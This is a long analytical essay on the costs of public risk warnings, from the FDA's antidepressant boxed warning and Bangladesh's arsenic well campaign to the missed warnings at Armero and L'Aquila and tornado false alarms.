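In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that antidepressants can increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. Critics believe that the warning frightened people away from treatment, much as the scares over the whooping cough and HPV vaccines did, and that more young people died by suicide as a result. The warning had better evidence behind it than those scares, because it was based on randomised trials. The warning clearly reduced treatment, but whether it caused deaths is much less certain.

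The cause of these deaths is unusually hard to establish. Taking an antidepressant might contribute to a suicide, and so might going without one, and the two deaths would look the same on a death certificate. The distinction is easier with vaccines, because a child who dies of measles after missing the vaccine did not die from the vaccine.

### Twenty-four trials and no suicides

The dispute is mainly about SSRIs (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors), the most widely used antidepressants. In October 2002 the British television programme Panorama reported that one of them, paroxetine, could cause severe mood changes that led some people to harm themselves. In May 2003 Britain's regulator told doctors not to prescribe it to anyone under 18. The FDA issued an advisory about paroxetine within days, and another about antidepressants in general that October.

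Drug companies had recorded side effects inconsistently, sometimes filing suicide attempts under "emotional lability". *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) describes how specialists at Columbia University reclassified the reports for the FDA without knowing which patients had received the drug. The FDA then pooled 24 trials, which followed more than 4,400 young patients for 4 to 16 weeks. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in 4% of patients on antidepressants and 2% of those on placebo. Most cases involved thoughts, not attempts, and nobody in the trials died by suicide.

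In October 2004 the FDA ordered manufacturers to put a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, on the label of every antidepressant. In May 2007 it extended the warning to young adults up to age 24.

*A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (Khan, Arora and Prasad, 2026) calls for the FDA to remove the boxed warning and argues that the evidence for it was never statistically significant. This is wrong for children and adolescents. Their relative risk was 1.95, with a plausible range of 1.28 to 2.98, so the increase was statistically significant. The criticism is fairer for young adults. *Emulating a randomized clinical trial with real-world data* reports that the FDA relied on 372 trials with 99,839 adults, in which the odds ratio at ages 18 to 24 was 1.62 but could have been as low as 0.97. From age 25, the drugs reduced the risk.

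The absence of suicides in the trials offers only limited reassurance. Roughly one in 200,000 American adolescents dies by suicide in any three-month period, so about 0.02 deaths would be expected among 4,400 of them. Even if depressed patients had 20 times the usual risk, the trials would probably have recorded no deaths. Most trials also excluded patients who were already suicidal, and participants saw clinicians regularly.

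Researchers also dispute how much the additional cases matter. In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, Pies (2026) objects to counting suicidal thoughts and attempts together, because most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide. Spielmans's team replies that suicidal thoughts predict later attempts among adolescents. They also point to a publicly funded trial in which 10 of 109 adolescents on the SSRI fluoxetine had a suicidal episode within 12 weeks, compared with 3 of 112 on placebo. These numbers are small but consistent with the pooled result.

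Doctors could still prescribe antidepressants under the warning, but the FDA told them to weigh the risk against the patient's need and to watch new patients closely. In a letter that Khan and colleagues quote, the FDA explained that a doctor who did not watch closely might mistake a drug reaction for a sign that the dose was too low, and increase it.

### What doctors and patients did

Newspapers and television covered the warning heavily, often with stories about individual children. One New York Times headline read "FDA links drugs to being suicidal".

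Most researchers have used a method called interrupted time series to study what happened after the warning. They fit a trend to regular measurements from before the warning, such as the share of adolescents on antidepressants in each quarter. They then extend the trend past the warning and compare it with what happened, looking for a sudden jump or a change in slope. Gradual changes that began earlier, such as growing acceptance of the drugs, are already part of the trend. But the estimated effect of the warning also includes the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time, and the extended trend becomes less reliable with every year.

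A "fall" in these studies can also mean that a rate stopped rising. If 2% of adolescents take a drug and the share has been growing by 0.05 percentage points a quarter, on that trend it would reach 2.4% two years later. If it is still 2%, this counts as a reduction of one sixth.

*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to records from 11 American health plans. It left out the five quarters from late 2003 to the end of 2004, while the warnings were coming out. The changes it reported for the last quarter of 2006 imply the following levels.

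| | Ages 10–17 | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On antidepressants, predicted by trend | 2.25% | 5.01% | 11.21% |
| On antidepressants, actual | 1.55% | 3.79% | 9.59% |
| Relative change | −31% | −24% | −14% |
| Psychiatric drug poisonings per 100,000, predicted | 9.2 | 11.9 | 10.0 |
| Psychiatric drug poisonings per 100,000, actual | 11.2 | 15.9 | 10.5 |

The warning never covered people over 30, so the fall in their antidepressant use was a spillover effect. Young adults also cut back before the FDA extended the warning to them in 2007, and the extension had no further visible effect. By then the FDA was also asking people to consider the risk of leaving depression untreated, which may have helped prevent a further drop, but the news was also less of a surprise.

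In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (2024), Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues reviewed 34 studies that measured outcomes after the warnings and kept the 11 with designs they considered strong enough. These studies found fewer diagnoses of depression and less treatment. The Hospitalist reports declines of 20% to 40% in visits to doctors about depression and 20% to 50% in antidepressant use.

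The warning was meant to lead to closer monitoring, but the only study in the review that measured monitoring found no increase. Fewer than 5% of patients had the check-ups the FDA recommended, according to *Warning labels on antidepressants could have unintended consequences* from Becker's Behavioral Health.

A drop in treatment would do less harm if the patients who stopped were those who needed it least. Spielmans and colleagues cite a national survey in which overall antidepressant use fell from about 2.25% to 1.75%, but did not fall among children whose parents described them as severely impaired. Overall use was back at its earlier level by 2009. In a separate study, with 40,309 young people newly diagnosed with depression, the share on antidepressants fell from 42% to 35%, but not among those with major depression. The share receiving psychotherapy rose from 64% to 67%.

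The increase in psychotherapy may be misleading, because that study included only people with a diagnosis. Suppose 100 young people were diagnosed before the warning and 64 of them had therapy. If diagnoses then fell by a fifth, to 80, and 67% of those people had therapy, the number in therapy would fall to about 54. The finding about severely impaired children is harder to dismiss, since they are presumably at the highest risk of suicide.

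### The stand-in for suicide attempts

Lu and colleagues concluded that suicide attempts had increased among young people. They used poisonings by psychiatric drugs as a proxy for attempts because hospitals recorded intent too unreliably. The increase was about 77 additional poisonings among 2.5 million adolescents and young adults.

The evidence for the stand-in came from a study that had compared it with better records of suicide attempts. Lu's team quoted the study's Canadian result, in which about 80% of these poisonings were suicide attempts. The American figure was 67%. Catherine Barber and Matthew Miller, who had co-written the study, wrote to object that the measure was poor and that five other sources showed no increase in attempts or suicides at the time. The psychiatrist Mark Olfson, quoted by PsychiatryOnline (2014), suggested that the increase in poisonings might reflect drug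 misuse, since accidental poisonings from stimulants had also been rising.

Lu and colleagues answer that the measure misses most suicide attempts, so the true increase was probably larger. That follows only if the additional poisonings were suicide attempts, and some of their other results raise doubts about this. When they counted poisonings by any drug, the increase disappeared among young adults and was smaller among adolescents. Antidepressant use also fell more among adolescent girls than among boys (35% and 26%), yet poisonings roughly doubled among boys and barely changed among girls. If untreated depression had caused the increase, one would expect poisonings to have risen among girls too.

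Even if the increase is taken at face value, it has to be weighed against any harm the warning prevented. About 7,600 fewer adolescents in the study were taking antidepressants than the trend predicted. If the drugs would have caused suicidal thoughts or behaviour in 2% of them, as in the trials, the warning prevented such episodes in about 150 adolescents, compared with 22 additional poisonings in that age group. This comparison is biased in the warning's favour, because the trials measured the risk in people starting treatment, and a poisoning is more serious than most of the episodes in the trials. It also leaves out any benefit the drugs would have had.

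### Did more young people die?

Lu and colleagues found no change in suicides in any age group up to 2008. But their data included only about three to nine adolescent suicides per quarter, too few to detect a moderate increase.

Some of the same researchers later used national death records for people aged 10 to 24. According to Psychiatric News, they compared the trend from 1990 to 2002 with the years 2005 to 2017, and this time reported an increase in suicides. Khan and colleagues put the excess at 2,365 deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults. These estimates depend on what the suicide rate would have been without the warning, and a trend from the 1990s is a poor guide to that over so many years.

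The timing does not fit well either. In the national figures that Khan and colleagues present, the suicide rate among 10- to 14-year-olds kept falling until 2007 and then rose. Among 15- to 19-year-olds, the rise began in 2009, when antidepressant use was already recovering. Among 20- to 24-year-olds, the rate had been rising since at least 2001, before any warning. A delayed effect is possible, but it would be hard to distinguish from other influences on young people in those years. The share of American adolescents with depression, for example, rose from 8.7% in 2005 to 11.3% in 2014.

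In 2007 Robert Gibbons and colleagues noted that American youth suicides had risen by 14% between 2003 and 2004, and predicted a further rise as prescriptions fell, but the 2005 rate was about the same as in 2004. Spielmans's team adds that the boxed warning, ordered in October 2004, could not explain the increase for that whole year, though the advisories and news reports had started in 2003.

Britain is a better place than the United States to test whether less prescribing caused many suicides, because prescriptions for young people fell further there, by 40% to 50% between 2003 and 2005. Suicides among 12- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales continued their earlier decline, and the trend in hospital admissions for self-harm in England did not change.

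Suicides did rise in the Netherlands, from 34 young people in 2003 to 51 in 2005, while prescriptions fell by 22%. Such small numbers can change a lot by chance. In Sweden, for example, youth suicides rose from 29 to 46 between 1998 and 1999, with no warning to explain the increase. In Manitoba, Canada, suicides also increased after the warning, but Aboriginal young people accounted for about three-quarters or more of them, and probably few of these young people had been taking antidepressants before the warning.

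Defenders of the warning sometimes rely on equally weak evidence. Spielmans and colleagues point out that suicide attempts in the United States later rose along with prescriptions, but acknowledge that this does not show cause. Both could have risen because more young people were depressed. They also cite studies in which young people on antidepressants had more suicide attempts than similar patients without them, but doctors tend to prescribe to the patients they worry about most, and researchers can only partly correct for this. Pies reviewed 13 studies that followed individual patients and found no increase in suicide deaths among the young.

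The warning probably left some depressed people without treatment that would have helped them, including adults it did not apply to. It may have contributed to some suicides, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. There is also no good evidence that it saved lives. No study in Soumerai's review found a fall in suicide deaths, and several researchers who wrote both that review and the 2014 study want the FDA to move the warning to a less prominent part of the label or remove it.

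### Boxed warnings in 2026

The FDA still requires the boxed warning. The 2024 label for the antidepressant bupropion is shorter than the original, and its box no longer includes the 4% and 2% figures that let readers see how small the risk was. In 2016, the FDA removed another boxed warning, about different psychiatric effects, from bupropion after a large trial found no increase in serious reactions.

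The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is pressing for fewer Americans to take SSRIs (WBUR, *RFK Jr. is pushing to wean Americans off SSRIs*, 2026). Kennedy told Congress that the box on their labels also warns of "homicidal behavior", but Pies points out that it does not.

Britain's medicines regulator is making its warning more prominent. MHRA (2026) announced in October that patient leaflets would have a new box directing readers to the information on suicidal thoughts, and that it expected packs to include a card explaining how to get help. The regulator said its aim was "not to discourage use" and told patients not to stop the medicine without speaking to a health professional. From 2027, patients will also receive a leaflet on benefits and risks at the first appointment where they discuss antidepressants. It is too early to know whether these changes will avoid the American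 result.

### Paracetamol in pregnancy

On 22 September 2025 President Trump told pregnant women to avoid paracetamol, sold in the United States as Tylenol, saying it would increase their babies' risk of autism. There was no new evidence for this, according to CIDRAP's *Tylenol use in pregnant women visiting ED dropped*. The physicians Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett measured how often American emergency departments ordered the drug, and found that orders for pregnant patients fell by 10% between the announcement and 7 December (Neporent and Cobern 2026, *Acetaminophen use dropped among pregnant women in ERs*).

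Orders for women of the same age who were not pregnant did not change significantly, so the announcement is the most likely cause, though Faust and Barnett say their data cannot prove it. The drop was smaller than the fall in antidepressant use, but it appeared within weeks. Most people take paracetamol at home without a prescription, so hospital orders cannot show how many pregnant women stopped using it. The study also did not measure whether going without it harmed any of them or their babies.

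## Arsenic warnings and well switching in Bangladesh

In 1999 the government of Bangladesh and aid organisations began testing the country's wells for arsenic and telling families to stop drinking from those with too much. Arsenic in water kills mainly adults, after years of exposure. Some of the water that families drank instead carried germs, which can kill a baby within days. A group of economists estimated that having to give up a well raised a household's child mortality by 46%. That figure is probably too high, but even a much smaller increase could outweigh the benefit to adults where families had no clean well nearby.

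### Wells that replaced ponds

Rural Bangladeshis used to drink mostly from ponds and other surface water, which spread cholera and dysentery. According to *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019), the government, UNICEF, the World Bank and others paid for about 8.6 million shallow tubewells between the 1970s and the 1990s. A tubewell is a narrow pipe with a hand pump on top, usually in the family's own yard. By the end of the programme, at least 94% of rural people drank groundwater, which contains far fewer germs.

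In the mid-1990s it emerged that much of this groundwater contained arsenic, which has no taste or smell and dissolves naturally out of the sediment. A 1998 survey found that about 20 million people were drinking water with more than 50 micrograms of arsenic per litre, which is the national limit and five times the WHO guideline of 10.

Long exposure to arsenic causes cancer and heart disease, but estimates of how many people it kills in Bangladesh differ widely. A 2010 study that followed more than 10,000 adults in the district of Araihazar attributed about 20% of all deaths there to arsenic. Buchmann and colleagues object that the study did not account for wealth, although villages with clean wells had 42% more assets. Another calculation, based only on strong evidence of causation, attributed 0.3% of the country's total disease burden to arsenic, compared with 7% to 12% for diarrhoea.

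### Red and green paint

Campaign workers tested almost 5 million wells and painted 1.4 million red for unsafe and 3.5 million green for safe. By 2004, about 80% of the population knew that well water might contain arsenic, up from less than 10% in the late 1990s.

About a fifth of the population changed its water source. *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh* (Wu, van Geen and colleagues, 2011) estimates that 30% to 50% of households with a high-arsenic well switched to a neighbour's low-arsenic well, which was often shallow too. The next most common alternative was a deep tubewell, which draws water from at least 90 metres below ground, where there is usually little arsenic. A deep well cost about $800, four times as much as a shallow one, so governments and charities paid for most of them and whole neighbourhoods shared them.

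Some people went back to ponds, and officials encouraged it. The 2004 national policy gave surface water priority over groundwater because its drafters feared that arsenic would reach the deep wells too. In March 2010 the health ministry's website still carried the message "Now time has come to return to our old habit", referring to the use of surface water.

Even a clean well can be a worse source if it is far away. A family with a pump in the yard draws fresh water whenever it needs some, but one that walks to a well stores the water at home, where dirty hands and cups contaminate it, and may have too little for a child dehydrated from diarrhoea. In Araihazar, people who switched to a safe well spent fifteen times as long fetching water. The test kits measured only arsenic, so the paint did not show whether the water contained germs.

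### Neighbours with clean and contaminated wells

Arsenic levels vary so much over short distances that 88% of contaminated wells are within 100 metres of a clean one, and nobody can tell before drilling whether a well will be contaminated. Families in the same village are therefore likely to be similar, except that those with contaminated wells had to find other water. Buchmann and colleagues used this to measure the campaign's effect in Barisal, a badly contaminated southern district where almost everyone with a contaminated well stopped using it.

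The researchers had birth and death records for 12,277 children born between 1980 and 2007, and in 2009 they tested the shallow well closest to each home. They calculated how much child mortality had changed after 2000 in households with contaminated wells and subtracted the change among neighbours with clean ones. Mortality in the two groups had followed almost the same trend until the campaign began. Afterwards, mortality before age five in the households with contaminated wells was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected from the trend among their neighbours, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 8.9.

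Mortality before age five fell in both groups after the campaign. Before adjusting for differences between families, it fell by about 5.8 points among households with clean wells and 1.1 points among those with contaminated wells. The additional deaths are those that a similar fall among households with contaminated wells would have prevented.

An earlier version by Field, Glennerster and Hussam (2011), with the same title, reported smaller percentages.

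| Increase in deaths | 2011 version | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Before age 1 | 2.0 points (27%) | 1.9 points (48%) |
| Before age 2 | 3.2 points (33%) | 2.9 points (63%) |
| Before age 5 | 3.9 points (28%) | 5.2 points (46%) |

The percentage increases in mortality are larger in the 2019 version mainly because it divides by lower base rates. For babies, the increase in percentage points hardly changed between versions, and in the 2019 version it was small enough to be due to chance. The newer base rates are also odd, because they imply that 4.6% of children died before age two and 11.1% before age five, although most children who die before five die as babies. The percentage-point increases are therefore a safer guide than the percentage increases.

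Several checks support the view that changing water sources caused the harm. Among households with contaminated wells, those whose wells had the most arsenic did no worse than those with less, so arsenic itself doesn't seem to explain the gap. The 2011 version also used a national survey, in which deaths from waterborne disease rose among the children of families who had switched, but deaths from pneumonia and fever did not. However, those families chose to switch and may have differed from the ones who didn't.

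The size of the effect is harder to believe. Diarrhoea caused about a quarter of deaths before age five, or roughly 2.8 of the 11.1 points. If it also accounted for all of the additional 5.2 points, deaths from diarrhoea almost tripled. The 2011 version gave a plausible range of 20% to 135% for the increase. The estimate is also based on few children, because those born after 2002 had not reached their fifth birthday by the 2007 survey.

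Wu and colleagues found a much smaller difference in diarrhoea itself. They examined about 60,000 episodes among young children in 142 villages in Matlab, south-east of Dhaka. Diarrhoea was 11% more likely with shallow wells that just met the national arsenic limit than with shallow wells that exceeded it, and 26% more likely with those that met the stricter international guideline. They think the layer of fine sediment often found above high-arsenic water keeps germs out. If so, a family that switched from a red well to a neighbour's green one may have got dirtier water even before carrying it home.

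They also doubt that tubewells did much to reduce child deaths, and attribute more of the reduction to better treatment, especially oral rehydration salts. If they are right, abandoning the wells should not have caused very many deaths. But trials of water treatment in poor countries suggest that cleaner water reduces deaths before age five by about a quarter, so a substantial effect is possible. Wu and colleagues also measured illness rather than deaths, and their comparison of wells leaves out families who returned to ponds. Some increase in child deaths seems likely, though probably less than 46%.

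### Adults who drank less arsenic

Buchmann and colleagues found no sign that giving up contaminated wells helped adults. After 2000, adults in households with contaminated wells died at 1.27 times the rate of their neighbours, although there had been no such difference before. They conclude that switching wells harmed adults as well. Earlier exposure could also explain the difference. Arsenic takes decades to kill, so people who began drinking from tubewells in the 1970s and 1980s would be expected to start dying of it around 2000, whether or not they had just stopped. The researchers also obtained ages at death from only 53% of households.

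More recent evidence, however, links reduced arsenic exposure to fewer deaths from chronic disease. NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025) summarises a study in JAMA by Fen Wu and colleagues, who followed adults in Araihazar for two decades and repeatedly measured the arsenic in their urine. The average level fell by more than half between 2000 and 2018, as workers labelled unsafe wells and installed deep ones. People whose levels fell from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as those whose levels stayed high, and about as likely as those whose levels had been low throughout.

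The study did not randomly assign people to cleaner water, so those who changed wells may already have been healthier or better off. The researchers adjusted for education, weight and smoking, but these may not fully capture differences in wealth, a problem Buchmann and colleagues raised about the earlier Araihazar study. Still, the study tracked changes in each person's exposure, and people whose arsenic levels rose had a higher risk of death. The true benefit may be smaller than a halving, but it is unlikely to be zero.

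### A deep well close to home

If distance and dirty water killed the children, having a deep well nearby should have protected them. In the 2019 version, the increase in mortality was largest where families had no deep well within 400 metres, and it disappeared where there were at least two deep wells for every ten births a year. This pattern is clear for deaths among babies, but it could be due to chance when all deaths before age five are counted.

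The 2011 version had reported the opposite, based on the national survey. Switching seemed to do as much harm in villages that relied on deep wells as in those that relied on ponds, and little harm only where there was piped water. The two results may be compatible, since a village can have a deep well that is too far away for many of its families. In slides from 2014, Field, Glennerster and Hussam noted signs that infant mortality had begun to fall among families who had switched, probably because new deep wells were closer to their homes. By 2022 the team had renamed the paper *The Lifesaving Benefits of Convenient Infrastructure*.

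Other studies of deep wells differ on whether the wells protect people from germs. *Protective benefits of deep tube wells against childhood diarrhea in Matlab, Bangladesh* reports that better access to deep wells may reduce both diarrhoea and arsenic exposure. *Access to safe drinking water* describes a programme that installed 107 wells in 2016 and 2017, typically less than two minutes' walk from people's homes. The wells were free of arsenic, but 34% tested positive for faecal contamination, compared with 46% of other wells in the same communities. In a randomised trial, *Do Community Water Sources Provide Safe Drinking* found that new community wells reduced arsenic but not faecal contamination in people's drinking water, because the water picked up germs on the way home and possibly in storage.

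### Child deaths now and adult deaths later

Suppose all 2,000 people in a village drink from red wells, and half of them are adults. About 50 babies are born each year, or 1,000 over 20 years. HealthDay's *Reduced arsenic exposure in drinking water linked to lower mortality* (2025) reports that 1,401 of the 10,977 people in the Araihazar study died of chronic disease, or about 128 per 1,000. If leaving the red wells halves that risk, it prevents 64 adult deaths in the village over the 20 years.

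The number of additional child deaths depends on where the families go for water instead. The first and last rows of the table below use Buchmann and colleagues' estimates for deaths before age five. The middle row assumes that deaths from diarrhoea rise by 26%, as cases of diarrhoea did in Matlab. A child who dies is assumed to lose 65 years of life, and an adult 15.

| New source of water | Additional child deaths | Adult deaths prevented | Years lost by children | Years gained by adults |
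|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deep well within 400 metres | 54 | 64 | 3,510 | 960 |
| Neighbour's shallow green well | 7 | 64 | 455 | 960 |
| Several deep wells close by | About 0 | 64 | About 0 | 960 |

Switching reduces the number of deaths in all three cases. Measured in years of life, as for the Fukushima nursing homes, it does great harm in the first case and is clearly worthwhile in the other two. The adults' gain of 960 years equals the loss from about 15 child deaths. The plausible range for child deaths in the first row is 9 to 100, so switching there probably, but not certainly, loses more years than it saves.

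These numbers combine results from three different districts, and the adult benefit is the least certain. If Buchmann and colleagues are right that adults did not benefit, even the middle row's estimate of seven deaths is too high. On the other hand, 20 years is too short to include the cancers that today's children would develop in middle age if they kept drinking arsenic.

The adult deaths also come late enough for officials to prevent many of them by installing deep wells. In Araihazar, the risk fell so far among people who stopped drinking arsenic after years of exposure that waiting another year or two for a deep well would probably have done adults fairly little harm. In the example, each year of delay leads to about three adult deaths, or 48 lost years of life, while sending families to distant or dirty water for that year leads to about three child deaths, or 176 lost years.

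Where there was no clean well nearby, it would probably have been better to build one before telling families to abandon the red one. Or adults could have fetched their own water from the distant well while small children kept drinking from the pump in the yard. Buchmann and colleagues suggest that shallow wells may be the better source for young children even if the water contains arsenic. Doing this permanently would be riskier, because some studies link arsenic to lower intelligence in children, although differences in wealth may explain part of that link.

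Mobarak and Van Geen (2019) report in *The Politics of Poison* that the government and charities have since installed more than 200,000 deep wells in Bangladesh, but that their locations did not give the best possible access to people still drinking contaminated water. They investigated whether local elites had captured the wells.

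## Disasters in which too little warning was given: Armero and L'Aquila

In the cases so far, people acted on a warning or an order, and some died as a result. Officials who want to avoid such deaths may wait for better evidence or try to keep the public calm. This can lead to a missed warning, which is a harmful event that nobody adequately warned about. In Colombia in 1985, a volcano warning did not reach most residents of Armero, and about 22,000 of them died. In L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, an official described a series of tremors as a good sign six days before an earthquake killed 309 people.

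### Armero, 13 November 1985

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in the Colombian Andes. The town of Armero lay 45 km to the east, just below the mouth of a river canyon. When an eruption melts the ice, the water picks up soil and rock as it runs down the valleys and becomes a lahar, a mudflow that can travel at 40 km an hour. In 1845 a lahar killed 1,000 people along the river and crossed the site where Armero later stood.

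Climbers began to report earthquakes and plumes of gas on Ruiz in late 1984. By October 1985 Colombia's geological institute, INGEOMINAS, had drawn a hazard map. *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness* (National Academies Press) reports that the map showed mud covering all of Armero if Ruiz erupted, and that the institute put the chance of catastrophic mudflows in an eruption at 100%. The institute could not say when Ruiz would erupt, but it noted that earthquakes like those on the mountain had accompanied large eruptions about 25% of the time.

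Members of Congress complained that the institute and the civil defence agency might scare people, and local officials feared a panic. American investigators who later interviewed survivors and officials found no sign that the information campaign had frightened anyone. The campaign was also vague about mudflows, the main danger. The brochure for Armero's region covered them alongside ash, gas, explosions and burning rock, and the volunteers who visited residents knew little about them.

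The National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991) reconstructs the last day. The investigators could not confirm every message, and some of the people who could have confirmed them had died.

| Time | What happened | How far the warning got |
|---|---|---|
| 3:05 p.m. | Steam explosion on Ruiz, then ash over Armero | INGEOMINAS's regional director recommends preparing to evacuate |
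| 5:00 p.m. | Emergency committee meets in Ibagué, the regional capital | Committee asks the police to alert their stations |
| About 6:00 p.m. | Evening mass in Armero | Priest reassures people; radio reportedly tells them to stay calm and indoors |
| 7:30 p.m. | Storm and power cuts | Red Cross in Ibagué reportedly orders an evacuation by radio |
| 9:09 p.m. | Main eruption begins to melt the ice | National television reports it, but most viewers recall no cause for alarm |
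| 9:45 p.m. | Mudflows are on their way down | Regional civil defence director tries to radio Armero and fails |
| 10:30 p.m. | Mud hits Chinchiná, west of the volcano | Officials in other towns radio Armero; one advises a colleague there to leave |
| 11:00 p.m. | Mud reaches Armero | Many residents are asleep |

The warning apparently reached some of Armero's officials, but investigators found no report of any systematic attempt to alert the residents. Some officials expected only ash, or a flood like a recent one that had done little damage. The mayor reportedly expected slow-moving mud that would leave plenty of time, and was saying over amateur radio that there was not much danger when the mud swept him away. Some families escaped because friends or relatives, probably in a town upstream, phoned to warn them.

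The National Research Council estimates that local officials had up to an hour and three-quarters to sound a general alarm in Armero. Many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. But the Council doubts that people would have left in the dark and the rain for a vague reason before anyone had seen the mudflow. By that evening, a warning could probably have saved only some of the town's residents. It could have saved more if they had already known what a lahar was and where to go. On 15 November, two days after the mudflow, the emergency committee was due to discuss how to pass a warning on to residents.

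In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, Voight (1990) concludes that the government had mostly behaved responsibly but was unwilling to risk losing money and political support by evacuating people early or unnecessarily. Scientists had foreseen the mudflows but could not say exactly when they would come, so waiting for certainty left almost no time to evacuate.

A false alarm in Armero would have killed few people. About 22,000 people died in the town and 5,000 survived, so it had roughly 27,000 inhabitants. If an evacuation had killed 1 in 1,000 of them, 35 times the rate in the Rita evacuation, about 27 people would have died. If it had also prevented 90% of the deaths from the mud, the warning threshold, meaning the probability of a mudflow above which evacuating saves lives on average, would have been 27 / (0.9 × 22,000), or about 0.14%.

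The 25% figure is far above that threshold, but it did not refer to any particular night. Spread evenly over a year, it comes to about 0.07% a night, too low to justify evacuating the town on a day with no new signs. A more realistic policy would have been to evacuate whenever the volcano threw out a notable amount of ash, which would have meant about six evacuations between September and 13 November, five of them false alarms. The six evacuations together would have killed about 160 people. Even if only half the town had still been willing to leave by the sixth, that evacuation would have prevented about 9,900 deaths from the mud.

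This calculation leaves out lost wages, looting and the political damage from being wrong five times in ten weeks, which seem to have mattered a great deal to the government.

### Reassurance in L'Aquila

L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, had felt small tremors for months when a stronger one, of magnitude 4.1, struck on 30 March 2009. A technician at a nearby physics laboratory had allegedly been predicting large earthquakes, and people were frightened. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, called its expert committee on major risks to meet in the city the next day. According to *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015), Bertolaso described the meeting, in a telephone call that investigators had recorded, as a "media operation" to reassure the public and "shut up" the technician.

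Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave a television interview before the experts had met. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* quotes him as saying, "The scientific community assures me that the situation is good". His reason was that the tremors were releasing energy, which would make a large earthquake less likely. Most scientists reject this idea. The experts concluded that a major earthquake was unlikely but that they could not rule one out. Early on 6 April an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 destroyed much of the city.

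In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. The prosecution had accused them of assessing the risk poorly and falsely reassuring the public, as the geoscience magazine Eos explains. The trial judge, Marco Billi, said that their guilt did not lie in failing to predict the earthquake. Many scientists abroad were outraged and thought that Italy had punished seismologists for exactly that, though nobody can predict an earthquake.

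In November 2014 the appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later. The appeal judges ruled that the experts could not be blamed for saying that the tremors gave no reason to think the risk had risen, although Cartlidge notes that many other seismologists think such tremors can raise it. The prosecutor, Romolo Como, had a better argument about the experts' silence. None of them objected when somebody at the meeting asked them about the idea that the tremors released energy.

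The case concerned only 29 of the 309 deaths. Witnesses said these victims would normally have run outside after a small tremor but stayed indoors that night because of the reassurance. The appeal court convicted De Bernardinis over 13 of the deaths and acquitted him over the other 16. Like the Japanese committees that certify disaster-related deaths, the judges had to decide what people would have done in other circumstances. Relatives' memories may have changed after the disaster, and some victims might have stayed in bed anyway. Other people may have died because of the reassurance with no one left to testify to it. Thirteen is therefore a poor estimate of how many people the reassurance killed.

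Civil courts have been less sympathetic to people who stayed indoors. In 2022 a judge cut compensation for deaths in one collapsed building by about 30%, ruling that the victims had been careless to stay there after strong tremors (Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, giudice taglia risarcimento*). L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti furono incauti* (2024) reports a similar ruling against the families of students who died. The claims differed from those in the criminal trial, but it seems harsh to blame residents for staying indoors after a senior official had told them the situation was good.

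Failing to predict the earthquake and giving false reassurance are different errors because they affect different precautions. Most series of small tremors end without a large earthquake, so evacuating the whole city for weeks might well have been wrong. But many residents already took the precaution of going outside after a tremor and waiting. Spending a few hours in a square or a parked car carried almost no risk of death, so even a very small chance of a large earthquake justified it. De Bernardinis could have said, without making a prediction, that a large earthquake was unlikely but possible and that people who felt safer outside should keep going out.

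Lucy Jones, a seismologist at the US Geological Survey, thought the acquittals were right. But she told Physics World (*L'Aquila verdict quashed*) that scientists should also take responsibility for how their information reaches the public.

### What false alarms cost

Officials in Armero and L'Aquila were afraid of alarming people for nothing. One reason for this fear is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard several false alarms ignore the next warning. Official tornado warnings in the United States are useful for studying this effect, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms and the proportion varies from place to place.

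*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared the casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other differences between them. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical difference between areas), tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more.

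If forecasters issued fewer warnings by waiting for stronger evidence, they would reduce false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to react. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and reaction time had about equal effects, so the weather service could not expect to save lives by improving one while worsening the other.

Their study measured deaths and injuries, and could only infer that people had ignored warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of a warning what they had done. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of a county's warnings that were false alarms went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. The relationship was weak, though, and differences in false alarms accounted for only about 4% of the variation in whether people took shelter.

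It is also unclear why false alarms would have this effect, because people hardly notice them. About 65% of Trainor's respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Respondents in counties with more false alarms did not reliably perceive more of them, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result.

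A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual share of tornado warnings that were false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take it. But about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and the average false alarm rate was 87%. Few counties had low rates for comparison, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

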